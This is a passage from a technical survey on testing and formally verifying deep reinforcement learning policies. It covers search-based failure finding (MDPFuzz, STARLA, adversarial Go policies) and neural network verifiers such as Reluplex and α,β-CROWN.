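The agent therefore loses at least $V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(t)$ from $t$, and the tester knows this without computing $V^*$. The values are averages, so in a game that involves chance, a difference between one run from $s$ and one run from $t$ may be due to luck. The tester has to repeat both runs or fix the random events.

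Software engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. It has the general form

$$\forall x, y:\quad r_i(x,y) \implies r_o(P(x), P(y)),$$

where $r_i$ relates two inputs ("$y$ is easier than $x$") and $r_o$ relates the results of running the program $P$ on them ("$y$ went no worse"). Gross and colleagues warn that such relations are necessary for correctness but not sufficient. An agent that crashes from every start never breaks this one. Someone also has to know which starts are easier. Eniser and colleagues defined this by hand, while *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* derives suitable pairs automatically for planning problems.

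### Random testing

The simplest search skips step 4 and draws every start at random. If a share $p$ of starts leads to failure, the first failure comes after $1/p$ runs on average. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) ran a CartPole agent from 100,000 random starts and saw 226 failures, so a random search should need about 442 runs on average to find one. Over 20 separate searches, the average was 491.5 runs.

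Biagiola and Tonella object that random starts rarely expose the failures of a good agent, and that each run may need a simulator that takes a lot of computation. Their program, Indago, learns from failures that occurred during the agent's training, as Uesato and colleagues' method did. It trains a classifier to predict failure from the starting configuration, then alters configurations to raise the predicted chance of failure. It runs the agent only from those with the highest predictions. On tasks with a parking car, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car, Indago found 50% more failures overall than Uesato and colleagues' sampling method.

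### Boundary states in Super Mario Bros.

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues find dangerous situations by having a separate program complete the task. In Super Mario Bros., for example, Mario has to run and jump through a level full of enemies and pits. The program tries one action after another, and whenever Mario dies, it goes back to the last state with an untried action, until it eventually reaches the goal.

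The search produces a reference trace, which is a list of actions that completes the level, and a set of boundary states along it. At a boundary state, Mario can still survive, but at least one action leads to a state from which he dies under every policy. The program marks a state on the trace as a boundary state if it had to back out of an action it tried there.

The same action can have different results if the game involves chance, so the program repeats each one. To see an outcome of probability $p$ with confidence $c$, it needs

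$$\frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

repetitions. For $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$ this is 22.

To test an agent, the program replays the reference trace up to a boundary state and then hands over control. The agent fails if Mario dies within 40 steps. The rest of the reference trace shows a way to survive from that state, so the start is not impossible. Further tests hand over control a few steps earlier or later, or insert every possible combination of a few actions before the handover. The tests with shifted handovers revealed failures at two boundary states where the basic tests had found none.

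Tappler and colleagues tested agents with different sets of available moves. The agent that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10% of the basic tests, while the one with the most moves failed about 38%. Across agents and stages of training, agents with higher returns usually had fewer failures (correlation −0.7). An exception was among the agents with little training, where the one that died least often also had the lowest return.

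The replay puts the agent in situations that another player reached and that the agent might never have reached by itself, so the 38% isn't a failure rate in ordinary play. The method also needs a task that a simple search can solve. Testing on such a task takes little computation. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents had taken several days on a computing cluster.

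### Breeding bad episodes

STARLA, a method by Zolfagharian and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm to search over whole episodes, combining and altering the best ones over several generations.

1. Run the agent from random starts to get a first population.
2. Score each episode by its return, by its probability of failure according to a classifier, and by the agent's certainty, meaning how much more probable its chosen action was than the runner-up. Low returns, likely failures and low certainty are promising.
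3. Cut two promising episodes at points where the agent was in similar states, and join the beginning of one to the end of the other.
4. In some episodes, alter one state slightly and let the agent play on from there.
5. After at most ten generations, run the best episodes and keep those in which the agent really fails.

Two states count as similar in step 3 if the agent predicts similar returns for every action. The program divides each prediction by a number $d$ and rounds up. With $d = 1$, predictions of (12.3, 9.6) and (12.8, 9.1) both become (13, 10), so the program may join episodes at these two states.

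A joined episode might be one the agent would never produce. When the agent departs from it in step 5, the program shows the agent the state from the joined episode instead of the real one, and discards the episode if the agent still chooses a different action. Some of the failures may therefore have depended on a slightly false observation. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this by arguing that the two states are usually close and that real sensors are noisy too.

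In 5,441 runs on CartPole, STARLA found 2,367 failures on average, and random testing found 1,789. In 2,948 runs on a version of MountainCar, STARLA found 466 and random testing found 390. If the random episodes in STARLA's first population count towards its budget of runs, its lead falls from 32% to 25% on CartPole and from 19% to 11% on MountainCar.

The agents were weak, however. The CartPole agent failed in a third of its episodes under random testing, so testers could tell it was unsafe without a genetic algorithm. The comparison provides little evidence about agents that fail once in a thousand episodes, for which testers most need guidance.

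### MDPFuzz and its replication

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs. MDPFuzz, Pang and colleagues' method, starts with a pool of random starts. It runs the agent from each one and again from a slightly shifted copy, and records the difference between the two returns as the start's sensitivity. Then it repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a start from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity. If three starts have sensitivities of 30, 15 and 5, it picks them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.
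2. Alter the start slightly and run the agent.
3. Record any crash.
4. Add the altered start to the pool if its return was lower than the original's, or if the run passed through unfamiliar states.

To judge familiarity, it fits a statistical model to the states seen so far and computes

$$d = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)},$$

where $p$ is an estimated probability density. A low $d$ means that the sequence of states is unusual. In 12-hour searches, Pang and colleagues found 598 crashes across five trained models, and reported that the familiarity model helped.

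Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, could not confirm that last claim. They found serious bugs in the published code. In a task where several agents must cooperate, the program stored references to starting states instead of copies. The states changed during each run, so the pool filled with final states, many of which were already failures. After they fixed the bugs, a simpler version without the familiarity model found more failures in three of the four original tasks.

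They then rewrote the method from scratch and gave each version 5,000 runs on seven tasks. The simpler version found at least as many failures in all seven, and the familiarity model more than doubled the total running time in six. Both versions beat random testing in every task except Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task in which the agent failed from only about 0.5% of starts. All three methods did equally well on that task, although the failures were clustered and a guided search should have been able to exploit this.

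### When the reward gives no guidance

MDPFuzz is based on the assumption that moving towards starts with lower returns leads to failures. In CartPole, every successful episode has a return of exactly 500. A start from which the agent barely saves the pole gets the same return as an easy one, so the sensitivity of the return to the start is 0 almost everywhere and can't guide the search. In Lunar Lander, the return can even guide the search to the wrong starts. Lin and colleagues found fairly low returns in the middle of the range of starts, where the agent landed safely, while the crashes were in a corner.

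Prior Random Testing uses neither rewards nor the agent's behaviour. It relies on the tester's idea of which starting states are hard, and otherwise spreads the test cases evenly. In CartPole, the hard starting states are at the edges of the permitted range, where the cart is far from the centre and the cart and pole are both moving fast.

The program places each new test case as far as possible from the nearest one already tried. Suppose the starts are numbers between 0 and 1, and the program has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The end point 1 is 0.3 away from the nearest test case, while 0.5, the middle of the widest gap, is only 0.2 away, so the program tries 1 first and 0.5 next. The method tends to try the edges early because an end point has a neighbour on only one side. If the hard starts are in the middle, the tester uses a simple formula to swap the edges with the middle.

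With several dimensions, finding the emptiest spot exactly is too slow. The program picks the dimension with the largest gap, sets its value, keeps only the old test cases close to this value, and repeats for the next dimension. It also adds a little randomness to each value.

The table gives the number of runs before the first failure, averaged over 20 searches per method. All four agents failed from fewer than 0.3% of random starting states. Humanoid is a simulated two-legged robot whose starting state consists of 47 numbers.

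| Task | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Prior Random Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| MountainCar | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

The number of runs before a random search finds its first failure has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so even with 20 searches the figures in the random column are uncertain by about 22%. Prior Random Testing's lead over random testing is much larger than that in every task.

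MDPFuzz did best in MountainCar, where starts with low returns surround the failures. However, its figure leaves out the preparation, in which Lin and colleagues gave it 2,000 random starts from which the agent succeeded. A tester collecting that many would expect to find about one failure in MountainCar and four or five in CartPole, and could have stopped searching after the first.

Prior Random Testing relies on the tester's intuition about where the agent will fail, which can be wrong. For MountainCar, Lin and colleagues expected the bottom of the valley, at about −0.5, to be the hardest place to start, but the failures clustered around −0.3. They also saw isolated failures in regions that looked easy. Spreading the test cases evenly gives the method some chance of finding these too.

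### Six methods on equal terms

Researchers usually test a new method on their own choice of tasks and rivals, and often leave out random testing. Kang and colleagues compared six methods under the same conditions. Besides random testing and the updated MDPFuzz from the replication, they included these four:

- QDFuzz looks for crashes that differ in behaviour as well as for low returns.
- G-Model trains a generative network on ordinary starts and then uses it to produce unusual ones.
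- CureFuzz favours starts that lead to situations a second network finds hard to predict.
- SeqDivFuzz breaks off runs that look too similar to earlier ones.

The researchers tested agents in MountainCar, BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot) and CARLA (a detailed driving simulator). The agents failed from 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random starts, respectively. Each method ran for 12 hours per environment, and everything was repeated five times. The table shows the average number of distinct crashes, along with the number of runs for BipedalWalker.

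| Method | MountainCar crashes | BipedalWalker crashes | BipedalWalker runs | CARLA crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 359,301 | 291 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 444,764 | 157 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 131,919 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 100,906 | 188 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 7,413 | 77 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 87,379 | 140 |

MDPFuzz came first in every environment, but only the BipedalWalker result is clear. In MountainCar, its lead over random testing was about 2%, no more than the variation between repetitions. In CARLA, its results varied by more than half of their average, and those of QDFuzz varied even more, so five repetitions are too few to show which of the two is better.

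Kang and colleagues attribute the success of MDPFuzz largely to its speed. Speed explains why it beat the slower guided methods, but not why it beat random testing, which was faster. On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz made fewer runs than random testing, but a larger share of its runs ended in a crash (3.3% compared with 1.8%). QDFuzz had the highest share, at 5.6%. It might therefore be the better choice on a physical robot, where the runs take most of the time.

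Random testing came second in two of the three environments because it spends no time deciding what to try next. SeqDivFuzz spent so much time comparing runs that it completed only 7,413 of them on BipedalWalker. SeqDivFuzz and CureFuzz also discard starts so strictly that they ran out of them before the 12 hours were over, within four hours on MountainCar and eight on BipedalWalker.

#### Many crashes of few kinds

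Two crashes counted as distinct if the start or the course of the run differed. A robot that stumbled in the same way from 1,000 slightly different positions would therefore add 1,000 crashes to the count. To better gauge how varied the crashes were, Kang and colleagues automatically grouped similar starts and similar runs and counted the groups.

| Method | BipedalWalker: kinds of start | BipedalWalker: kinds of crash | CARLA: kinds of start | CARLA: kinds of crash |
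|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |

The 291 crashes that MDPFuzz found in CARLA fell into only two groups, while random testing found about half as many crashes, which fell into six. We would expect less variety from MDPFuzz because it keeps altering starts that have already done badly. This also helps explain why it did so well here and so poorly in Lin and colleagues' CartPole test, since finding many crashes near a known one is a different task from finding the first.

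No method did best on both measures. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz found crashes from eight kinds of start, but the robot fell in only two kinds of ways. The grouping into kinds is rough, and some averages vary a lot between repetitions, so small differences in the table mean little.

The methods hardly ever found crashes from the same starts. Kang and colleagues conclude that the methods explore different regions, and they recommend combining the methods. The advice is sensible, but the lack of overlap is weaker evidence for it than it seems. A BipedalWalker start consists of 15 continuous numbers, so even two searches of the same small region would almost never hit exactly the same start.

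#### Retraining on the crashes

A list of crashes is most useful if it helps to repair the agent. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker agent on a mixture of 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 ordinary ones, separately for each method's crashes. Then they searched again for 12 hours. QDFuzz found 2,418 crashes before retraining on its own crashes and 1,414 afterwards, a drop of 41.5%. For MDPFuzz the drop was 19.5%, for random testing 8.1%, and for CureFuzz there was none. (The counts before retraining are lower than in the main comparison.)

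The gains were less impressive when a different method did the second search. MDPFuzz found 11,702 crashes in the agent retrained on QDFuzz's crashes, up from 8,952. Random testing found 48% more crashes after the agent was retrained on CureFuzz's. Only the agent retrained on SeqDivFuzz's crashes did better against all six methods, which found between 2% and 80% fewer crashes. SeqDivFuzz had found just 85 crashes at that point, so a small, varied collection can be more useful for retraining than a large, repetitive one.

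The researchers also ran every retrained agent from the same 1,000 random starts. The original agent had failed from 16 of them, and the retrained agents failed from between 13 and 26. The agent retrained on MDPFuzz's crashes failed from 13, including nine from which the original had succeeded. These numbers are too small to rank the methods, but they show that retraining can introduce new failures.

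### Opponents trained to win

In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the agent's environment, so a tester can search for an opponent that beats the agent instead of a starting state from which it fails. The usual way is to freeze the agent and train a second one by reinforcement learning, with a reward for beating the first.

The best-known example comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. Their adversary could use a frozen copy of KataGo's network to predict its replies.

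An early version of the attack got KataGo to pass while the adversary still had a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. Human players would agree to remove such stones, but they count under the computer rules used in the test, so the adversary won on points. Whether this is a real failure depends on the oracle, and some Go players thought it was not.

This objection does not apply to a later attack. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't recognise the danger until it is too late. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs, and a human expert learned to use it to beat them without a computer's help.

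KataGo had played millions of training games against copies of itself, but neither its results nor its playing strength revealed this weakness. The copies had no incentive to build such a position.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this fault: training on hand-made positions of this kind, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all the defended programs, mostly with new variations on the ring. Go is a favourable case for a defence, because its rules are simple and exact and the programs are extremely strong. The result resembles the one from BipedalWalker, where an agent retrained on the crashes found by one method often did worse against those found by another.

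### What an empty search means

When a search finds a failure in a deterministic simulator, anyone can rerun the agent from the same configuration and see it fail again, just as they could check a counterexample from a mathematical solver. The tester doesn't need a confidence interval, and only has to justify the oracle and show that success was possible. The failure doesn't show how often such starts occur or why the agent went wrong. In *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026) say that finding the root cause of a failed run is largely unexplored, even in the simpler case they study, where the policy is sound but some of its actions don't work as intended.

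A guided search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. After $n$ random runs without a failure, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The rule doesn't apply to a guided search, because its starts are not a random sample of the situations the agent will face. The agent may be reliable, or the search may have missed the situations in which it fails.

In Lin and colleagues' study, a MountainCar agent failed from 56 of 100,000 random starts. G-Model found a failure in only one of 20 searches, each of up to 100,000 runs. Its generative network trained poorly and put many test cases at the edges of the permitted range, while the failures were nearer the middle. Someone who applied the $3/n$ rule to one of the 19 unsuccessful searches would have put the failure rate below 0.003%, but the measured rate was 0.056%, almost 19 times as high.

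No agreed method exists for converting the effort spent on a guided search into a degree of confidence. A tester can report the search method, the range of starting conditions and the number of runs, and can add a batch of purely random runs, to which the $3/n$ rule does apply. Running the same search on an older version of the agent with known failures also helps. If the search misses those failures, finding none in the new version is very weak evidence that it has none.

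## Proving properties of the policy network

A search can miss failures, but for single decisions a verifier can often prove that there are none.

### The question put to the verifier

In step-wise verification, as Marzari and colleagues define it, the tester supplies the network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of unsafe outputs $Y$. The verifier has to decide whether

$$\exists x \in X:\; f(x) \in Y.$$

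If no such input exists, the policy is safe on $X$.

Amir and colleagues, for example, set the rule that their navigation robot must not drive into an obstacle straight ahead when another direction is free. The laser readings are in metres, capped at 1, and the target's direction and distance are scaled between 0 and 1. The network's outputs $y_0$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are scores for driving forward, turning left and turning right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score.

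- $X$ contains every input in which the middle laser reads between 0.135 and 0.185, the other six read between 0.2 and 1, and the target's distance is at least 0.2.
- $Y$ contains every output with $y_0 > y_1$ and $y_0 > y_2$.

The laser sits in the middle of the robot, so no reading can be below 0.135. If the robot drives forward when a reading is below 0.185, it hits the obstacle within two steps.

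$X$ contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody can try them all. Many verifiers instead compute an over-estimate $R$, a set that contains every output the network can produce on $X$ and possibly some that it can't. Three things can happen:

- $R$ and $Y$ have nothing in common. The policy is then safe on $X$.
- $R$ lies entirely inside $Y$. Every input in $X$ is then unsafe.
- $R$ lies partly inside $Y$. This settles nothing, because the network may never produce the outputs in the overlap.

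In the third case, the verifier can still prove a violation by finding one input in $X$ that gives an output in $Y$ when the network is run on it. The formal definition in the survey by Marzari and colleagues counts only the second case as a violation, but one such input is enough.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. A verifier that only computes over-estimates can be sound, but it isn't complete.

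### Interval bounds and splitting

Most of the networks in this field use the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two such neurons:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

The tester wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5, so $Y$ is the set of outputs above 1.5.

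The simplest method computes an interval for each neuron's output, layer by layer. Since $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, each of the two neurons outputs a value between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This interval overlaps $Y$, so it proves nothing. The true maximum of $y$ is 1, because the two neurons can never be positive at the same time, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent.

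Splitting the region at $x_1 = 0.5$ gives a tighter bound. If $x_1$ is at most 0.5, then $x_1 - x_2$ is at most 0.5 and $x_2 - x_1$ is at most 1, so $y \le 1.5$. If $x_1$ is at least 0.5, the two limits swap and again $y \le 1.5$. The two halves cover all of $X$, so the property holds. Splitting $x_2$ at 0.5 as well produces four squares, and the bound on each of them is exactly 1.

Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure:

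1. Compute an over-estimate of the outputs on the region.
2. If it misses $Y$, the region is finished.
3. Otherwise, run the network on a few inputs from the region. If one of them gives an output in $Y$, stop and report it as a counterexample.
4. If none does, split the region and repeat the procedure on each part.

Running the network on $x = (1, 0)$ gives $y = 1$, which refutes the claim that $y$ stays below 0.9, so no amount of splitting could prove it.

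The verifier can also split on a neuron instead of an input. If the first neuron is active, meaning that $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second neuron outputs 0 and $y = x_1 - x_2$. If the first neuron is inactive, $y = x_2 - x_1$. Both expressions are at most 1, so one split on a neuron proves as much as two splits on the inputs.

### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. If a neuron's input $z$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, its output has a kink at 0. The method encloses the kink between two straight lines:

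$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

In the example, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ for both neurons, so the upper line is $(z+1)/2$ and

$$y \;\le\; \frac{(x_1 - x_2) + 1}{2} + \frac{(x_2 - x_1) + 1}{2} = 1.$$

The inputs cancel, which gives the true maximum without any splitting. This is unusual, because in a deep network the gaps between the lines add up from layer to layer and the verifier has to split.

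The slopes of the lower lines also matter. If the two neurons have slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the lower bound is $y \ge (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)(x_1 - x_2)$. The minimum of this bound is 0 when the slopes are equal, which is the true minimum of $y$, but it falls to −1 when the slopes are 1 and 0, which is worse than the plain interval bound.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which runs on graphics processors, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent. This is the "α" in its name. The "β" part adds the conditions from splits on neurons, such as "this neuron is active", to the bounds. α,β-CROWN came first in the 2025 round of an annual contest for verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the contest in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and note that the best tools are converging on this combination of linear bounds and branch and bound.

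### Constraint solvers

A different approach treats the network as a system of equations and looks for a solution that breaks the rule. Without the ReLUs, the equations would be linear, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, could solve them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended simplex to handle ReLUs.

The solver gives each neuron two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input. In a worked example, the network computes $y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, and the solver checks whether any $x$ between 0 and 1 produces a $y$ between 0.5 and 1.

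1. All variables start at 0. This makes $y$ too small, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. For the sum to come out right, the solver raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. The first neuron's input is still 0, which contradicts its output. The solver raises the input to 0.5, which forces $x = 0.5$.
4. The second neuron's input is now −0.5 and its output is 0, as it should be. All constraints hold, so $x = 0.5$ is a solution.

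The solver never had to treat a neuron's active and inactive states as separate cases. In larger networks, it does so only for neurons it has had to correct five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after the solver had done this for about 10% of the neurons, the rest could each be in only one state.

The solver Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from a prototype called ACAS Xu, which warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs and chooses between "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn. Reluplex answered all eight simple questions in a test with a four-hour limit, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The best of five general-purpose solvers answered three.

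Realistic properties took longer. One is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in a range of situations with another aircraft directly ahead. The solver proved this for all 42 networks it applied to, in about 11 minutes each. Another property, about distant and slow aircraft, took almost three hours per network on average, and the solver ran out of time on four of the 45. The 2025 competition allowed the tools 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property.

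Marabou, the verifier that Amir and colleagues used, is a successor to Reluplex and combines a simplex solver with over-estimates of the kind described above.

### Why the problem is hard

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with $n$ of them has up to $2^n$ combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so the limit is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Good bounds rule out most of these combinations, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

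Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, using a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle asks whether someone can set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause, such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", is satisfied. A ReLU network can represent any such puzzle. One way to build it is to let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and to give each clause a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is violated. For the clause above, the neuron is

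$$\text{ReLU}(c - a - b),$$

which equals 1 only when $c$ is true and both $a$ and $b$ are false. The first output of the network is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if no clause is violated.

The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the puzzle. The second output therefore adds up $x - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ over all variables $x$. This expression is 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1, and positive in between. An input solves the puzzle if the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0.

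A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle. Nobody knows of such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This result concerns the worst case, and trained policies are often much easier to verify. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that uses 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable 3-SAT puzzles, because their answers are known in advance and can be used to detect faulty verifiers.

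### Wrong verdicts

Verifiers can have bugs, and many use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. Katz and colleagues used it for speed and checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps, but they say this does not guarantee soundness.

In 2025, the competition's organisers discovered that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Under the tolerant rule, NeuralSAT, which came second, had 17 wrong or unsupported verdicts and 2,425 accepted ones. SobolBox had 437 wrong or unsupported verdicts, but it relies on sampling, and its developer describes its "safe" verdicts as unsound. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

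A tester can easily check a counterexample, but a verdict of "safe" comes with no evidence that is easy to check. Kaulen and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Until verifiers provide such proofs, a tester can run a second verifier, or try the first one on a network with a known, well-hidden violation. The competition has a benchmark of such networks, in which every property is false.

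### Mapping all unsafe inputs

One counterexample doesn't show whether a policy breaks a rule on almost all of $X$ or only a small part of it. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) define the violation rate as the share of inputs in $X$ that lead to an unsafe output. To compute it, they use a verifier to check whether each region contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, they cut the region in half and check each half. Otherwise the region is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. In their small example, with inputs rounded to two decimal places, 8,951 of 10,201 inputs were unsafe, a violation rate of 87.7%.

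Counting unsafe inputs exactly is at least as hard as finding one. In the 3-SAT network above, every solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one unsafe input, so a program that counts the unsafe inputs also counts the solutions. Counting 3-SAT solutions is #P-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for counting problems, so counting unsafe inputs is #P-hard.

The shape of the unsafe region can also make it hard to cover with rectangles. Suppose that in the earlier two-input example, outputs of 0.5 or more are unsafe. The unsafe inputs then form two triangles in opposite corners of the square, which together cover a quarter of its area. No finite number of rectangles can fill a triangle exactly. On a grid of 20 by 20 small squares, those that are entirely unsafe cover 90% of the triangles, but covering 99% takes a grid of 200 by 200. A program can save computation by splitting only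 the squares along the sloping edges, but with more inputs, the number of boxes along the boundary becomes enormous.

Approximate methods therefore stop early. The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares several of them. PREMAP uses linear relaxation and reports only regions it has proved unsafe. RF-ProVe uses sampling and accepts a small error. In the VCAS task, an aircraft has to avoid collisions, and in Dubins rejoin, an aircraft has to join a formation.

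| Task | Method | Share of unsafe region found | Error | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| Lunar Lander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 |
| Lunar Lander | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
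| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

On VCAS, the probabilistic method was about 20,000 times as fast as the exact one. (The survey's lead author also helped develop RF-ProVe, and the figures come from that work.) Covering 90% is enough for a developer who wants to know where to collect more training data, but not for someone who wants to block the agent from acting in unsafe situations, because the agent would still make unsafe choices in the part that the map leaves out. Blocking requires a method that includes every unsafe input, even if it also includes some safe ones.

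If only the size of the unsafe region matters, there is a shortcut. The 2023 paper by Marzari and colleagues repeatedly cuts $X$ so that about half of a sample of violations lies on each side, then keeps one side at random. After $s$ cuts, the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count, and the program multiplies this count by $2^s$. The result is right on average, because each violation has a chance of $1/2^s$ of ending up in the piece. It therefore exceeds $2^\beta$ times the true count with a probability of at most $2^{-\beta}$. The program divides the result by $2^\beta$ and takes the smallest of $t$ independent attempts. This number is a valid lower bound on the true count with a probability of at least

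$$1 - 2^{-\beta t}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and ten attempts, that is 99.9%.

### Unsafe inputs that testing missed

A violation rate is a share of the region $X$, not the probability that the agent will fail in use. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues show how different the two can be. They trained 25 agents on Jumping World, a grid in which an agent has to reach a target without moving into an obstacle. Each agent took about 120,000 actions in tests, and none collided.

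A verifier based on intervals and splitting nevertheless found unsafe inputs in agents from all five training seeds. These inputs made up between 0.05 and 0.09 of the input region (presumably per cent, like the other figures reported with them). At 0.05%, the agents would have had about 60 collisions in 120,000 actions if they had met all inputs in the region equally often. They evidently met the unsafe inputs far less often than that. When the researchers started sampling close to the counterexamples, the collision rate rose to between 1% and 2%.

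Corsi and colleagues conclude that the agents were not safe to deploy. That conclusion depends on whether the situations the agents face may change and whether someone could deliberately steer an agent towards the unsafe inputs.

### The 780 robot policies

Amir and colleagues checked 780 policies against six requirements, and only two policies met all six, despite the policies' high success rates in training. The researchers trained them with PPO, DDQN (a variant of DQN) and Reinforce (a basic policy-gradient method). They ran each algorithm with 52 training seeds and kept five versions from each run, which gave 260 policies per algorithm. Checking all 780 policies against each requirement required 4,680 verification queries.

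The table shows how many of the 260 policies violated each requirement.

| Violation | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives into an obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Drives into an obstacle slightly to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Drives into an obstacle slightly to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternates forever between right and left turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Turns left forever | 56 | 5 | 26 |
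| Turns right forever | 56 | 120 | 30 |

The scores gave no reason to prefer any of these policies over the others, but the verifier found clear differences. PPO produced the fewest collisions, while Reinforce was better at avoiding the alternating loop. DDQN policies also tended to lose learned behavior during training. In 21 cases, a later version from the same training run broke one of the two endless-turning rules that an earlier version had obeyed, compared with ten cases for Reinforce and one for PPO.

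The loops involve several decisions, so checking for them required a description of how the sensor readings change from one decision to the next. The researchers arranged the lasers 30 degrees apart, the same angle by which the robot turns. After a right turn, six of the seven readings shift by one place and only one is new. The researchers could then join copies of the network into a single verification problem, using two copies for the alternating loop and twelve for a full circle.

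The extra copies made the problem much harder. Collision questions usually took seconds and the alternating loop took minutes, but the full circles took hours. Almost 30% of the full-circle questions had no answer after twelve hours, so the last two rows of the table are minimum figures.

The researchers also used the verifier to measure how cautious a policy was. They checked whether the robot would ever drive forward with an obstacle at a given distance, then used binary search to find the shortest distance at which it would. Of the two policies that passed, one could drive forward with an obstacle just over 42 centimetres away, and the other only if the obstacle was at least 88 centimetres away.

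#### Comparison with a gradient attack

Amir and colleagues also looked for collisions with a gradient attack. This is a fast search that starts from one input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most increases the score for driving forward. The attack found violations in 1,421 of the 2,126 cases where the verifier had found one. It used only one starting point per question, so a more thorough attack would probably have found more.

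#### A margin in the definition of a violation

The guarantee for the two successful policies is weaker than it might seem, because the researchers counted a violation only if the forbidden action outscored the others by a certain margin. For PPO, which produced both policies, the margin in the collision questions was 4.8, larger than the winning action's lead in three quarters of ordinary decisions. Amir and colleagues reasonably chose the margins to make the three algorithms comparable, but a policy that preferred driving into an obstacle by a lead of 3 would have passed. Someone who wanted to deploy one of the two policies would have to repeat the proof with no margin.

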